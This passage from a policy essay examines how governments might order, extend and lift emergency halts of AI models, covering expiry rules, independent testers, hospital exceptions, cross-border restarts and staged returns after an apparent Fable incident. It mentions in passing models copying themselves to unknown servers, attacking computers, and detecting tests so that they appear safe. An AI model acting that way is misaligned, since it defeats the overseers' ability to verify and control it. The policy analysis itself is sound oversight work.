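The scheme suits a society-wide halt, which would give a government extraordinary control over the economy. Its weakness is that the majority needed to extend the halt grows with time, whether or not the danger shrinks. If copies of a model were still on unknown servers after six months, a fifth of the House could block an extension and let the developer start more copies. Ackerman would answer that a lasting danger calls for ordinary legislation, which needs no special majority. But in the United States, an ordinary law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds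 vote in both chambers to override a veto. A legislature that adopted his scheme for AI should therefore start writing a permanent law in the first weeks of a halt.

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how an expiry date can fail. An emergency under the act lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renew emergencies routinely. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of power unconstitutional in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto to end one. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

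These rules would apply directly if a president halted AI under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which depends on a declared national emergency. The halt would have an expiry date, but the president could renew it every year, and such a date limits the person who issued an order only if someone else has to approve the renewal.

### Should whoever ordered the halt also lift it?

The official who ordered the halt knows why it was ordered and can correct a mistake quickly. If engineers in the 02:00 case discover by morning that the copies were harmless and the software relaying the stop commands was broken, the minister should be able to end the halt within the hour, without convening a committee.

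Leaving every restart to that official is riskier. Lifting an order early can look like an admission of error, so an embarrassed minister may keep a harmless model off. A minister can also use the delay to demand concessions, and a company losing revenue every day is in a weak position to refuse. Anthropic's promise about future models went beyond repairing Fable. A president who wants the industry running again can also pressure a secretary to lift an order too soon.

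The better rule would depend on what investigators find. If the alarm was false, the official who ordered the halt could lift it alone. If the danger was real, a body that neither ordered the halt nor earns money from the model would also have to confirm that the repair works before a restart. Extending the halt beyond the first week would require approval from a second institution, such as a court for one model or the legislature for a society-wide halt.

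A minister under pressure could evade this rule by calling a real danger a false alarm. That would be harder if the minister had to publish the reasons and the technical body had the same logs. The body should also be able to suspend the model again for a few days if the logs contradict the minister's account.

### If the cause is still unknown after a week

Under Sobel's amendment, an unexplained failure could keep a data centre closed indefinitely, because nobody who doesn't understand the failure can show that they have prevented it from happening again. If the order instead expired automatically, the system would return with the fault still in it.

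Investigators may have to run the model to find the cause before the halt can end. A halt order should therefore allow a few copies to run on machines with no outside connection, supervised by someone who doesn't work for the developer. In the meantime, the developer could offer customers an earlier version if there is some evidence that it doesn't have the problem. Renewing the halt for another week would be fair if the investigation was making progress, but much less fair if officials had the logs and nobody had read them.

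### If hospitals need the system back

British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to Maldonado. Keeping a model off does more harm when hospitals need it, but their need doesn't make the model safer.

The threshold for ordering a halt, *F*/(*F* + *M*), also works for deciding whether to continue one, if *F* is now the loss from another week offline and *M* is the loss from restarting a system that is still dangerous. With the earlier figures of 1 and 20, the threshold for the general public is about 5%. For a hospital without a good substitute for the system, *F* might be 5. If the hospital's copy had no internet access and couldn't use other software, *M* might also fall to 5, and the threshold would be 50%. If there were a 30% chance that the fault remained, officials should restart the hospital's copy and leave everyone else's off.

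The AI agency can estimate the danger, but a health regulator is better placed to judge what patients are losing. Only losses that a backup can't cover should count in favor of a restart. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Such a requirement would help hospitals and stop a developer from winning an early restart by making itself indispensable to them.

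### If one country restarts first

Countries that halt a system together may end the halt at different times, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. The European regulator followed in January 2021, and China's didn't approve the aircraft until December 2021. The later regulators could keep the plane out of their own airspace while they decided.

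A country can't easily keep out an AI model that another country has restarted. If country B restarts a system that country A still considers dangerous, the copies in B can attack computers in A even if nobody in A uses the model. B's developers also gain customers, which puts pressure on A to restart before it finishes its own tests. Each government could decide for itself whether to restart a model that had only behaved badly towards its users. If the model had attacked computers in other countries, B should at least share its test results before the restart and give A time to object.

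The countries should also compare the expiry dates in their laws. Britain's emergency regulations lapse within 30 days, for example, while an American export order can last indefinitely. Otherwise, a halt that both governments still want could end in one country because its government missed the deadline to renew it.

### If the only experts work for the developer

The developer's engineers will often be the only people who understand a repair well enough to explain it. They should supply the evidence, but someone else should choose the tests.

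Suppose there is a 30% chance that a repair has failed, and a test catches 80% of failed repairs. If a sound repair always passes, a pass lowers the chance that the repair has failed to 7.9% (0.06/0.76), which is still above the 5% threshold. Passing a second, equally accurate test lowers it to 1.7%, but only if the two tests miss failed repairs independently. A second test by the same team, using the same assumptions, might barely lower it at all.

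The government testers who examined Fable's new filter were independent of Anthropic but not of Lutnick, whose department runs their centre. The public also knows their verdict mainly through Anthropic's announcement. A finding on whether a system may restart would be more convincing if it came from testers who answer to neither side and publish it themselves.

The people who assess a halted system need more than a few days to understand it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposal for outside verifiers to test a model throughout its training, development and deployment, and to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Some of these verifiers would therefore know the model before anything went wrong. Rival developers could also lend experts, but rivals might benefit from delay, so their experts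 should advise on the tests and have no vote on the result.

### Which systems return first

In a staged restart, a system returns in steps, and officials or engineers monitor each step before allowing the next. A cautious sequence might start by testing isolated copies, then admit a small group of known users, and connect the model to the internet and other software last. Restarting this way limits the damage if the repair has failed. But if a model can detect when people are testing it, the absence of problems in isolation is only weak evidence that the repair worked.

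The June restart gave some customers access before others. Mythos, the more capable model with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable because the government could name everyone who would have it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", roughly the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. That check was sensible, but Lutnick chose the list, and a company left off it had no process for asking to join. Anthropic then restored Fable on its own platforms and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as it could.

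The order in which developers restart would matter far more after a society-wide halt. If one team of inspectors needed a week to clear each of five developers, the first would have four weeks to win customers from the last. An official free to choose the order could reward a friendly company without issuing an unlawful halt. A fairer plan would restart essential services first, under rules written beforehand, and restart the developers' general products on the same day or in an order drawn by lot. But a common date would hold back developers that had repaired their systems early, and a lottery might put the least prepared company first. Inspectors could reduce both problems by drawing lots only among developers that had submitted a complete repair for testing.
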